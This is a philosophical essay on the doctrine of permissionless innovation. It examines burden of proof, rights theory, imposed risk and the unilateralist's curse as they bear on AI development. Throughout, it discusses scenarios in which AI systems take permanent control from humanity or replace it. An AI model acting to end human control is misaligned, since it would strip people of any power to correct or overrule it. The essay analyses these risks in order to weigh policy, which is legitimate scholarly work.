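# Permissionless innovation and the claimed liberty to build technology that could replace humanity

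## What permissionless innovation claims and where it came from

Permissionless innovation is the doctrine that people may develop and release new technology by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them must first make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Its best-known advocate is Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst who wrote two editions of a book on it while at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. Advocates have applied the doctrine to ride-hailing, home rentals, drones, genetic tests and artificial intelligence.

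The usual definition comes from the first edition of *Permissionless Innovation*, in which Thierer (2014) wrote that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default". He added that an invention should go ahead unless someone can show that it will bring serious harm to society, and that "problems, if they develop at all, can be addressed later".

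Under the first half of that definition, a person with a new device can put it on the market without applying for approval. It stays there until officials who dislike it act and give reasons. Thierer calls the underlying issue the "permission question": must the creators of a technology get the blessing of public officials before they develop and deploy it? In the United States, a drug company must get that approval, but the founders of a website don't have to.

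The second half, about addressing problems later, covers the cases where the optimism proves wrong. Once harm has occurred, the responses are lawsuits, recalls, fines and new rules. In Meyer's *Entrepreneurs Should Be Innocent Until Proven Guilty*, an interview about the book, Thierer named torts, property law and contract law among the tools. Letting people go first is reasonable only if someone can put things right afterwards, which requires people to notice the harm in time and working courts and legislatures to respond to it.

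### From open networks to a general policy

Nobody seems to know who coined the phrase. Thierer said in a talk published on the blog Technology Liberation Front that he had not been able to find out. Some credit Grace Hopper, a computer scientist and United States Navy rear admiral, for her remark that "It's easier to ask forgiveness than it is to get permission", though Thierer found no sign that she used the phrase itself. Others credit Vint Cerf, one of the engineers who designed the internet's basic standards.

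The idea is easier to trace than the phrase. On the old telephone networks, only the operator could add a service, and a regulator oversaw the operator. The internet's designers followed the end-to-end principle, under which the network only carries data and the machines at its edges determine how the data are used. Anyone with a connected computer could therefore add something new. Daigle (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, a post for the Internet Society, gave the World Wide Web as the prime example. Tim Berners-Lee wrote it without asking any central authority, and people who found it interesting downloaded it. Jari Arkko, then chair of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, made the same point about Facebook in the IETF's *Permissionless Innovation* (2013). Facebook's founders needed no permit, new network or commercial negotiation.

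For these engineers the gatekeeper was often a private company. Cerf, Crocker, Reed and colleagues (2009), in *FCC Net Neutrality Letter*, wrote to the head of the American communications regulator to support rules against discrimination by internet providers. They called themselves advocates of "permissionless innovation" and wanted to stop providers from making each newcomer strike a special deal. Cerf (2012), in *Keep the Internet Open*, used the phrase against a governmental threat, the proposals to bring the internet under the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

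Free-market writers objected to using the term for private permission as well. Manne (2014), in *Permissionless innovation does not mean “no contracts required”*, argued that it should cover only permission from government. He observed that nobody complains of having to ask a landlord before renting a shop, and argued that using someone else's network or copyrighted work is no different. After readers told him that Cerf had coined the phrase with private obstacles in mind, Manne added a note conceding that his version was the "bastardized" one but maintaining that it was better. Thierer's usage is close to Manne's. Permission from a government or an owner is not the consent of bystanders, who may have to live with the result.

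The policy history begins before these documents. Until the early 1990s the American government barred commercial use of the internet, and a 1982 MIT handbook warned students that sending email for profit over ARPAnet, the internet's predecessor, was illegal. The Clinton administration reversed this approach. The White House's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997) stated that "the private sector should lead" and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade. President Clinton ordered federal agencies to follow these principles in a directive published in the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997).

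The Framework contains much of the later doctrine, though not the phrase "permissionless innovation". It lists licensing requirements among the dangers to be avoided, and accepts regulation only as a necessary means to "an important goal on which there is a broad consensus". It also leaves government a substantial role in protecting privacy and intellectual property, preventing fraud, ensuring competition, and perhaps guarding the soundness of electronic payments.

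In the expanded second edition of *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) credits the Framework and the decisions around it with the internet boom that followed. One of those decisions, Section 230 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, shielded online platforms from liability for what their users post, which removed one of the remedies the doctrine relies on for problems to be "addressed later". The boom may therefore show that free entry works, but it is weaker evidence for free entry in exchange for redress afterwards.

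Thierer's own contribution was to extend the idea beyond the internet. He complained that internet enthusiasts ignored its use elsewhere, and he wanted the same approach for "atoms" as for "bits", meaning cars, drones, medical devices and 3D-printed objects as well as software. This is the step that most needs defending, because early web services mostly affected people who had chosen to try them and could stop using a bad one, while drones also fly over people who never bought one.

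In the 2016 edition, Thierer added an answer to the question he said readers had asked him most, which was when precaution makes sense. He allowed it for harm that is "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic", and gave uranium and bazookas as examples. But in *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance*, Thierer (2020) defended innovators who sidestep laws they find outdated or illogical, and asked the public to tolerate "a certain amount" of this. Daigle had used "permissionless innovation" for innovation within technical standards and local laws, under the subtitle "Openness, not Anarchy", but by 2020 the phrase also covered some people who break those rules.

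### A rule for lawmakers or a liberty against everyone

People who invoke permissionless innovation often treat two claims as one. The first is a rule of thumb that lawmakers, when in doubt, should not require permission, because that usually turns out better. The second is that innovators have a moral liberty, so neither officials nor neighbors may stop them without sufficient reason, regardless of how well the policy works on average.

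When the stakes change, it matters whether permissionless innovation is a rule of thumb for lawmakers or a moral liberty. A rule of thumb rests on a track record, so a legislature can set it aside for a technology unlike anything in that record without wronging anyone. But a legislature that overrides a liberty owes its holder a justification. A rule for lawmakers also leaves open whether a particular developer acts rightly in going ahead, since many wrong acts are legal. A moral liberty would partly answer that question.

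Thierer presents permissionless innovation as a rule of thumb. In 2016 he called it "the best default position to begin debates about technology policy" and denied that it was "an absolutist position". In his talk on the Technology Liberation Front he described it as "setting our public policy defaults closer to green lights rather than red ones". The glossary of the 2020 book describes it "As a policy vision". He also separates law from ethics, warning against turning every sound ethical principle into a legal command and granting that precaution may be far wiser when families or businesses adopt it for themselves. A company that shelved its own dangerous product would not violate his doctrine.

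Thierer does use moral language. His column *Defending Innovation Against Attacks From All Sides* argues that because technological change is the main source of growth and human flourishing, "we have a moral obligation to defend it". That obligation rests on the benefits of innovation, so it would not apply to a technology that ended human flourishing. It also gives an inventor no claim against other people.

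In his 2020 book, Thierer comes closer to claiming a liberty. He derives the freedom "to tinker and try" from rights to pursue happiness, speak, learn and move about, which people have "simply by nature of being human beings". But in the same paragraph he limits this freedom with the condition "So long as we do not bring harm to others". Torrance and von Hippel (2015) make a similar legal argument in *The Right to Innovate*. They reviewed the fundamental rights in the United States Constitution and elsewhere and concluded that individual citizens have strong legal protection when they innovate and share what they learn. However, constitutional rights mainly restrain governments, and a right against the state does not entitle anyone to endanger other people. These works offer some support for the moral reading, but someone who wants to defend it would have to supply most of the argument.

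### What replacement means

In 2014 Thierer mentioned "dystopian sci-fi scenarios of the machines taking over our lives and economy" as the kind of fear that new devices are bound to provoke, then turned to privacy and safety. People debating AI now take the scenario more seriously, so it needs a definition.

Replacement here means that AI systems take humanity's place. It has three forms. In extinction, no humans are left and AI systems carry on. In permanent loss of control, people survive but lose for good the power to correct, overrule or switch off the systems that determine what happens. In a gradual handover, people and institutions pass work, decisions and resources to AI systems a piece at a time until little that matters depends on humans. A handover may well end in loss of control or extinction, but it is a separate form because it happens through steps that can each look harmless,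 many of them voluntary.

Advocates of succession would welcome such an outcome. Most developers would not, so we need to distinguish what a builder intends from what a builder foresees. For example, a company that dams a river to drown a village intends the flooding. If it builds the dam for electricity, knowing that the reservoir will cover the village, it foresees the flooding but does not intend it. If the village is downstream and the company knows only that dams have occasionally burst, a flood is merely possible.

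A result can also be foreseeable even if the person responsible never thought about it, as long as a reasonable person in that position would have seen it coming. A foreseeable result doesn't have to be likely. Most drunk drivers get home, but a crash is a foreseeable result of driving drunk because there are specific reasons to expect one, beyond the fact that anything might happen. Much of the dispute between the two sides is about whether there are specific reasons to expect AI to replace humanity, as with the drunk driver's crash, or only a general possibility, as with a dam that might burst.

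Thierer's exception for catastrophe does not clearly cover technology that could replace humanity. Extinction is tangible, irreversible and catastrophic, but people disagree about whether it is near, and in his 2016 table Thierer also treats a harm's being "highly improbable" or on an unclear timeline as a reason against precaution. A gradual handover fits the exception even less well, because its early steps are mundane and look reversible. He did say that the case for prudence is easier to make where "the future of what it means to be human" is at issue, giving genetic experimentation and human cloning as examples. He has since written about AI directly, and the R Street Institute's *AI Governance and Open Models* (2026) presents his discussion with two other policy scholars about what role government should have in setting the pace of AI.

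### Burden and standard of proof

The main rival to permissionless innovation is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protective action against serious possible harm before anyone has proven the harm. Thierer usually presents it in its strictest form, in which developers must prove that an invention will cause no harm. He has also said that the principle comes in many versions.

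The two disagree largely about the burden of proof, which is the duty to make the case. The side with the burden loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a driver stands trial for running a red light and injuring a cyclist. The prosecution has the burden of proof, so if the witnesses contradict each other and the jury cannot tell what happened, the driver goes free, although nobody has shown that he is innocent.

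The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden of proof to win. In a criminal trial, it is proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the cyclist sues for damages, she bears the burden, but she usually need only show that her account is more likely true than not. If the jurors in both trials think it 70 percent likely that the light was red, the criminal jury must acquit and the civil jury must find for the cyclist.

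Thierer borrows this language when he says that innovators should be "innocent until proven guilty", which puts the burden of proof on those who object. The standard they must meet varies with his wording. His definition in the 2016 edition requires a "compelling case", but elsewhere in that edition he wants "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothesized, harm". In the Technology Liberation Front talk, "concrete potential harm" is enough. A passage from the 2020 book, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, lets innovators proceed "unless we can agree that a compelling reason exists" to stop them, which seems to let any determined minority block a restriction.

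These differences hardly matter for a taxi app, because regulators can wait until harm appears and then act. They matter a great deal for technology that could replace humanity, because nobody could produce clear evidence of actual extinction in time to use it. Objectors would therefore always lose under a standard that requires clear evidence of actual harm, but they could at least argue their case under one that accepts "concrete potential harm".

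Criminal courts favor the accused because most people think it worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. By the same reasoning, a default in favor of innovation needs the judgment that wrongly blocking a technology is usually a worse mistake than wrongly allowing it. Thierer's slogan leaves this judgment out. It is plausible for ride-hailing and home rentals. Does it still hold when a foreseeable result of the technology is that AI replaces humanity? And who must then prove what, and to what standard, before anyone goes ahead?

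## What kind of liberty this is, and its limits when others bear the risk

Thierer mostly defends a rule for lawmakers. Anyone who makes the stronger claim, that developers have a moral liberty to build, has to explain what kind of liberty they mean. "We have a right to build this" could mean that the company does nothing wrong by building, that others must not interfere, that no legislature may forbid it, or that the company may decide the matter for everyone else.

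### Four things a "right to build" could mean

The usual way to separate these meanings comes from the American law professor Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he showed that lawyers used "right" for several different relations between people. He thought formal definitions of these relations were "always unsatisfactory, if not altogether useless" (quoted in *Hohfeld on Rights*), so he explained each one by pairing it with the other person's corresponding legal position.

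| What you have | What it means | Everyday example | What the other person has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone owes you something | You lent a neighbor your ladder, so she must return it | A duty |
| Privilege | You have no duty to refrain | You may sit on an empty park bench | No claim that you stay off |
| Power | You can change someone's claims or duties | By selling your bicycle, you make it the buyer's | A liability, meaning exposure to the change |
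| Immunity | Someone cannot change your claims or duties | Your neighbor cannot sell your bicycle, whatever she signs | A disability, meaning a lack of power |

A privilege is the weakest of the four. Alspaugh's *Hohfeld's Legal Relations* quotes Hohfeld's example: "The privilege of entering is the negation of a duty to stay off." If you may sit on the bench, it follows only that you wrong nobody by sitting there. If someone else sits down first, she hasn't wronged you either.

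A privilege also holds only against particular people. If a landlord lets a tenant play the drums at night, but the tenant has promised the family downstairs that he will stop at ten, he has a privilege against the landlord to play at eleven but none against the family. Similarly, a developer who breaks no law has a privilege against the state, but that does not show it has one against anyone else. It has an unqualified privilege to build only if nobody has a claim that it refrain. Philosophers also apply Hohfeld's scheme to moral relations, where the same point holds. Calling the building of AI a liberty therefore does not answer a bystander who says she has a claim against it, because whoever calls it that has already assumed she is wrong.

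A privilege to build something is also not a power to change everyone else's standing. Someone who locks the doors of a parliament stops its members from passing laws, but he doesn't become entitled to pass laws himself. Likewise, if a company built an AI system that took permanent control, people would keep their moral claim to govern themselves but lose the ability to act on it. The company could not have given the system the authority to govern them, because it never had that authority. Even people's authority over themselves may have limits. John Stuart Mill, for example, denied that anyone could validly sell himself into slavery.

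This does not condemn innovation that merely makes some people worse off. Cars ruined the carriage makers, but the car companies did them no wrong by competing, because carriage makers had no claim to their customers. A developer can say the same about many of the jobs that AI may eliminate, but not about killing people or permanently ending their control over their own affairs.

Advocates of permissionless innovation want a claim against interference, which is more than a privilege because it would require officials to keep out of the way until they have justified stepping in. Thierer does not ask for an immunity, since he concedes that a good enough case can justify a ban. Legislatures ordinarily have the power to impose new duties on businesses, so they can end a developer's legal freedom. The constitutional rights that Torrance and von Hippel reviewed come closer to immunities, because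 an ordinary statute cannot remove them.

### The presumption in favor of liberty

Mill made the classic case for leaving people alone in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. He thought people usually look after their own interests better than officials would, and that a society learns by letting individuals try different ways of living. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), he put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, as permissionless innovation does.

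But Mill set limits that the doctrine's advocates seldom mention. He thought "a definite risk of damage", whether to one person or to the public, took a case out of the province of liberty and into that of morality or law. He also regarded selling goods to the public as a social act, which society may in principle regulate. He supported free trade because it gave better results, not because merchants had the liberty he claimed for opinions and private life.

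Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, developed the harm principle in more detail in *Harm to Others* (1984). He argued that a legislator who must choose between imposing a duty and leaving people free should leave them free, other things being equal, because coercion always needs a special justification. He also defined harm narrowly. Losing a job to a better candidate sets back a person's interests, but it counts as harm only if someone also wrongs her.

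For cases where harm is only possible, Feinberg proposed a sliding scale. The graver the possible harm, the less probable it has to be to justify a ban, and the more valuable the dangerous activity, the more reasonable it is to accept the danger. On this scale, someone who objects to an AI system needs to show that the chance of replacement is too high given what the world would lose and what the system offers, but not that replacement is likely. Thierer starts from the same presumption as Feinberg, but in some passages he sets a much higher standard by demanding clear evidence of actual harm.

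The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that people have a general right to liberty. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he gave the example of New York making Lexington Avenue one-way. He argued that this takes away drivers' freedom to go the other way but violates no right, so the city only needs to show that the change serves the general interest. But a government may not silence a speaker merely because most people would be better off if it did. Dworkin concluded that people have rights to particular liberties, such as speech, and he derived those rights from a more basic right to equal concern and respect.

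Dworkin's objection weakens the presumption considerably without refuting it. A government that forbids something still owes people a reason, since a pointless ban makes lives worse for no benefit. But an ordinary reason is enough unless the activity belongs to one of the specially protected liberties. Publishing a mathematical proof probably does, while selling access to an AI system looks more like driving down Lexington Avenue. An advocate who wants to hold the state to Thierer's "compelling case" standard therefore needs a further argument. The most plausible one is that officials restrict too much when they can act on ordinary reasons, which again makes the presumption a rule of thumb for lawmakers.

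### When may someone forbid a risky act?

Most acts that endanger people hurt nobody. Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher who favored strong individual rights and a minimal state, took up this difficulty in the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He described each person's rights as a boundary that others may cross only with her consent, then asked why they shouldn't be allowed to cross it without consent if they pay full compensation afterwards. Allowing this would closely resemble permissionless innovation's promise to address problems later, and Nozick rejected it as a general rule.

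He argues partly from deterrence. Suppose a man can gain $1,000 by trespassing, with a 20 percent chance of getting caught and losing $3,000 in compensation, trial costs and embarrassment. His expected gain is 80 percent of $1,000, or $800, and his expected loss is 20 percent of $3,000, or $600, so he trespasses. If compensation is the only penalty, people who are hard to catch will keep crossing boundaries.

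Compensation afterwards also divides the gains unfairly. Suppose you would pay up to $500 to hold a concert in my field, and I would accept as little as $200. If you have to ask, we will bargain and settle somewhere in between. If you may use the field without asking and compensate me later, you owe me only the $200 that leaves me no worse off, and you keep the whole $300 gain.

Nozick also argued that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding frightening acts, even when the victims would receive full compensation. He imagined someone announcing that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would spend the month jumping at noises, even if you thought $2,000 a fair price for a broken arm. You would not be afraid in this way if he had said he might take your car and compensate you. People whose arms are never broken also spend the month afraid, and nobody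 compensates them for it. Nozick added that some injuries may have no adequate compensation, and that a rule of "act if you compensate" would in effect forbid those.

He thought some crossings could go ahead without consent in advance, because sometimes nobody can tell beforehand who the victim will be, or asking everyone would cost more than the act is worth. He would allow some of these acts, with payment afterwards, if they do not spread fear and their benefits are large enough, but he admitted that he had no precise principle for drawing the line.

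Risk makes the line harder still to find, because it is unclear how high the chance of violating someone's rights must be to count as a violation. Nozick considered multiplying the probability of a harm by its size and forbidding anything above a fixed number. But he could see no principled place to set that number, because in the natural-rights tradition even stealing a penny violates a right. A community could forbid a risky act, allow it if the actor compensates anyone he hurts, or allow it if he pays everyone he endangers, including those he doesn't hurt. Nozick thought that paying everyone might be the fairest of these policies, but that calculating and collecting so many small payments would be very cumbersome.

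Nozick also held that if we forbid someone to do something risky, those who gain the extra safety must compensate him for the disadvantage. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and he loses a great deal if we forbid him to drive, so they should make up for this, for example by helping him pay for taxis. Nozick would not extend this to a manufacturer who wants to use a dangerous new process and has other profitable options. Even on this libertarian account, then, an AI company would have no right to compensation merely because its neighbors had stopped it from taking its most profitable course.

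Of Nozick's policies, only prohibition would work for an AI system that has some chance of permanently ending human control, unless the chance is so small that we should treat it as an ordinary risk of life. Compensating the victims afterwards would not work, even if the company could afford it, because they would be dead or unable to enforce payment. Compensating everyone endangered would require billions of payments, at a price nobody knows how to set.

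Developers may well say that the risk they impose is too small to frighten anyone. But Nozick noticed that many such acts can add up to a serious danger. Banning them all would be needlessly strict, so someone has to decide which ones to allow, and he had no good account of how people could do this without a central authority. A gradual handover poses the same problem, since no single firm's part in it would endanger anyone much.

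### Why strict rights forbid too much

Rights this strong cause problems even when extinction is not at stake. Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, observed that people have long associated natural-rights theories in the tradition of John Locke with laissez-faire government, and argued that the theories look very different when applied to pollution. Chimney smoke and car exhaust enter other people's lungs without their consent. If crossing someone's boundaries without consent violates a right, and so does merely risking it, then nobody may heat a house with coal or drive to work, and a theory meant to protect people's freedom would forbid almost everything they do.

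Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, reached the same impasse by considering consent. If people need the agreement of everyone they endanger, one resident can veto another's car, and the other can veto her coal stove. The result would be "a society of stalemates". Ignoring any risk below a set probability doesn't help much, he argued, because a theory of rights gives no basis for choosing that probability.

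The strongest philosophical support for permissionless innovation is that ordinary activities also impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Someone who objects to an AI system needs to show more than that it exposes her to such a risk, since her own driving does the same to other people. Some imposed risks must be permissible, and we need a way to tell which.

One option is to set rights aside and choose whatever minimizes expected deaths. Hansson tested this with a hypothetical gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas leads to 10. Yet a reasonable manager might refuse to send one man to a nearly certain death.

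Adding up expected deaths also works best when there are many cases. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year, because good and bad luck even out over many accidents. Hansson pointed out that luck cannot even out for a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life. It could not even out for the replacement of humanity either. A long record of innovations that turned out well on average is a good reason to accept the next ordinary risk, but if humanity were replaced, the people harmed would have no later successes to make up for their loss.

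### Which risks may people impose on each other?

In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder judged that attempts to say which risks are compatible with people's rights were still only "philosophical sketches". Three of these attempts are worth testing on driving, a chemical plant beside a town, and an AI system that might end human control.

The legal scholar George Fletcher proposed, in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), asking whether people endanger each other to a similar degree. Two careful drivers on the same road do, so neither owes the other anything for the ordinary danger of traffic. A pilot endangers the people below him far more than they endanger him, so if he crashes into a house he should pay, even if he flew carefully. Driving mostly passes this test, though motorists endanger cyclists and pedestrians more than the reverse. The chemical plant fails it, because the townspeople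 pose no comparable danger to the plant. The AI system fails it too, because although rival developers may endanger each other about equally, they also endanger people who pose no such danger to them, such as a farmer in Peru.

Fletcher, though, was writing about who should pay for accidents, not about what to forbid. His answer works for the plant, which can keep operating and pay for the damage it causes. By his test, the AI system's risk is one-sided, but compensation would come too late to help.

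Hansson's condition is different. Everyone starts with a right not to be put at risk, and others may override it only if the risk belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving meets this condition for nearly everyone, since even a woman who never drives receives parcels and may one day need an ambulance. Hansson also gives the case of a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the population outweigh the total damage to health. The people who live next to it bear all of the damage and receive only a small share of the benefits. The factory would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis but fail Hansson's condition, unless the neighbors get something that makes the arrangement fair to them, such as cleaner equipment or a real share of the profits.

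The AI system could still meet Hansson's condition. A developer could argue that everyone stands to gain from new medicines and cheaper goods, and that ordinary people already accept the dangers of other technologies for similar gains. But each person has to benefit, not just the average person. A patient with an incurable disease might reasonably accept a chance of replacement that a healthy twenty-year-old would refuse. If most of the money goes to the company's owners, everyone else takes the same risk for a smaller gain. Sharing a risk fairly also takes time, because people have to take turns imposing it and bearing it, as they do when they drive on some days and walk on others. If people lost control in a single event, they would have no chance to take turns.

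People also probably don't accept the danger just by using the products. *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982) examines when people have accepted a risk and when others have imposed it on them, in cases such as reactors, dams and laboratories containing dangerous organisms. Just as switching on a lamp doesn't mean agreeing to live below a weak dam, asking a chatbot for a recipe doesn't mean agreeing to let its maker risk the loss of human control.

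Philosophers disagree about whether an act that endangers people but hurts nobody wrongs them. *Property and Half-Torts* (Fennell 2007) calls the distinction between a risky activity and a harmful outcome a core insight of tort theory. A drunk driver who gets home safely has done only the risky part, and the pedestrians he endangered ordinarily cannot sue him for damages. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American moral philosopher, was reluctant to add a separate right against risk to the right against harm. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek defended one in *Imposing Risk* (2017). He compared endangering someone to hiding a trap on a path through the woods, which deprives walkers of a safe path even if none of them ever steps in it. He argued that risk takes away safe options, and therefore some of people's control over their own lives, so whoever creates it owes them a justification.

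On Oberdiek's view, a careful driver can easily justify the danger she creates, while a drunk driver wrongs the people along his route even if he hits none of them. Parents near the chemical plant who keep their children indoors have lost something even before a leak occurs. The trap comparison is weaker for AI in one respect, because a remote chance of losing control takes away no particular option today. But losing control could leave people unable to choose any option later, and they cannot move away from that risk as they could from the plant.

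If Thomson's reluctance is right, people cannot complain that a developer has already wronged them by imposing the risk. They can still object because of the harm it might cause, which is a good reason to stop someone. The dispute matters more for who has to give reasons. Hansson and Oberdiek expect the person who creates a danger to justify it to the people who bear it, whereas under Thierer's default those people must justify stopping that person.

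### When several developers each decide alone

Even if every AI developer wanted only what is good for everyone and judged the danger honestly, there would still be a problem, because they judge separately and any one of them can go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

The idea of the unilateralist's curse comes from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to pay too much. Armstrong (2016) noted in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else who took part thinks the winner paid too much. When several people can each launch a project that affects everybody, the most optimistic of them is like the winning bidder, and that person's judgment decides what happens even if the typical judgment is sound.

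Suppose an AI system is too dangerous to build, ten developers could build it, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging that it is safe to proceed. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one proceeds. In general, if each of N developers errs with probability p, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With twenty developers and the same 10 percent error rate, that chance rises to 88 percent. To reduce it to 10 percent with ten developers, each developer's error rate would have to be about 1 percent.

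In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each agent's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, there is about an even chance that at least one of four agents goes ahead, even though none of them is greedy or biased. Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of Thomas Austin, who brought rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so before him. He reportedly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

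The 65 percent figure assumes that developers' errors are independent, but real developers hire from the same pool and run similar tests. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the chance would fall back to 10 percent, but their agreement would then be poor evidence that the system is safe. Competition probably raises the risk again, since a developer who expects a rival to go ahead has less reason to hold back.

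Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which each agent becomes less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The simplest way to do this is to share evidence and discuss it, but the agents may still disagree, and some evidence is dangerous to share. An agent who cannot consult the others can still lower her estimate by asking what the project would be worth if hers were the most optimistic estimate in the group. In one version of the model, each of two agents should act only if she estimates the project's value at more than about half a standard deviation above zero. With four agents, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation.

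They can also leave the decision to someone else, such as a legislature or a majority of those able to act. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers together. They held off until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines. If the ten AI developers voted and the project needed six votes, the chance that it wrongly goes ahead would fall from 65 percent to about 1 in 7,000, assuming their errors are independent.

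Deciding who should have a vote is hard. A vote limited to those who could build the system excludes anyone who decided years ago that it was too dangerous and never acquired the means, so the voters would tend to be optimists. Bostrom and colleagues also considered giving a vote to everyone the project would affect, which fits better with Hansson's and Oberdiek's concern for those who bear the risk. National laws solve only part of the problem, because the country that views the project most favorably may still allow it.

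Requiring agreement can also block good projects. Suppose the AI system is safe and very useful, but each of the ten developers has a 60 percent chance of wrongly judging it too dangerous. If each can act alone, the chance that someone builds it is more than 99 percent. If building it takes six votes, the chance drops to 17 percent. A rule that lets any one person stop a project creates the curse in reverse, as Bostrom and colleagues point out using the example of vetoes in the UN Security Council. This is another reason not to give everyone a veto over every risk.

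A broader objection to Bostrom and colleagues' principle is that following it might have made the past worse. They admit this, and also that people now credit much important progress to dissidents who acted against the judgment of their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study of the Vietnam War, although most of the officials who could have done so presumably thought it wrong. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) called it "embarrassing for our argumentation" that Galileo, too, apparently should have given way to the Church. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses their concession about the historical record to argue against them.

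They have several answers. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed. Earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias toward acting alone did them good, and scientists today may need it less. The 2013 draft adds that the many successes of science might amount to a single large gamble that happened to succeed, in which case they are little evidence of whether the gamble was wise. This last answer is the least convincing, because someone could use it to dismiss any track record.

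A better answer is that Galileo and Ellsberg told people things, and those who disagreed could go on arguing. Ellsberg's leak carried some danger to others, but if it was a mistake, the government and the public could still deal with the results. If a developer wrongly releases an AI system that ends human control, nobody will be able to overrule the decision afterwards. That is a good reason to require wider agreement before such a release than before publishing a book, even if this sometimes delays a system that would have been safe.

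## Who must prove harm, and how much proof is enough

Whoever decides on a release, whether one developer, a group that votes or a legislature, needs a rule for when the evidence is unclear. Thierer's rule favors the developer, so how much it permits depends on what objectors must show.

### What an objector has to show

Under Thierer's default, a company that plans to release an AI system doesn't have to defend the release until someone, usually an official, has argued against it. Critics must then produce evidence, though they have little of it, since the company holds the test results and the records of what went wrong in training. Courts sometimes correct for this kind of imbalance, but Thierer's default does not. In many places, for example, a cloakroom that loses your coat has to show that it took proper care, because it knows what happened and you don't.

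The objector then needs a "compelling case", which in Thierer's 2016 book includes a "rigorous benefit-cost analysis". She has to estimate the harm a restriction would prevent and the losses it would cause, in figures where possible. She also has to show that the restriction is likely to work, that it won't create worse dangers, and that gentler measures such as education or industry standards would not be enough.

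If a city wanted to ban delivery robots from its sidewalks after one knocked over a pedestrian, officials would have to estimate how many people the robots will injure, compare this with the value of cheaper deliveries, and explain why a speed limit wouldn't be enough. They would also have to consider whether a ban would put more vans on the road. These are good questions, and the city can count collisions while it answers them. Someone who objects to an AI system because it might take permanent control has no similar record of past cases to use as evidence.

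An objector can instead appeal to Thierer's exception for tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic harm, which he says could require "at least a light version of the precautionary principle". *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, a Reason magazine column by one of his Mercatus colleagues, shortens the list to "irreversible, immediate, and catastrophic consequences" and leaves it to regulators to make the case. It accepts precautions against drones flying directly above airport runways but rejects the near-complete ban on commercial drones then in force. So even an objector who succeeds may win only a limit on the most dangerous uses.

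In his 2016 table, Thierer adds that the harm should be "highly probable". He doesn't mention probability in the sentence that states the exception, and it is unclear whether a harm must meet every condition in the table. His examples, such as bazookas, suggest that it doesn't have to. Most people who want a bazooka would presumably never fire it at anyone, but governments restrict bazookas because the harm would be so bad if someone did. If the same reasoning applies to AI, an objector doesn't have to show that replacement is probable.

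### What "immediate" excludes

Thierer's reluctance to act against harm on an unclear timeline makes sense when a delay gives people time to learn and adapt, as with the worry that children will forget how to write by hand. But some serious harms take a long time to appear. Workers who breathed in asbestos often fell ill decades later. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, lists asbestos, leaded gasoline and climate change among the problems societies have struggled to fix as they arose, though he thinks that for each of these there are thousands of innovations whose early problems people largely overcame.

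The date of the harm also matters less than the last chance to prevent it. A boulder released at the top of a long hill may take a minute to reach the houses below, but the time to stop it is before its release. An objector could reasonably ask that "immediate" refer to the deadline for acting. Some recent warnings about AI concern that deadline. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported in November 2026 that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, thought Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that what people do over the next year will greatly affect the future they live in.

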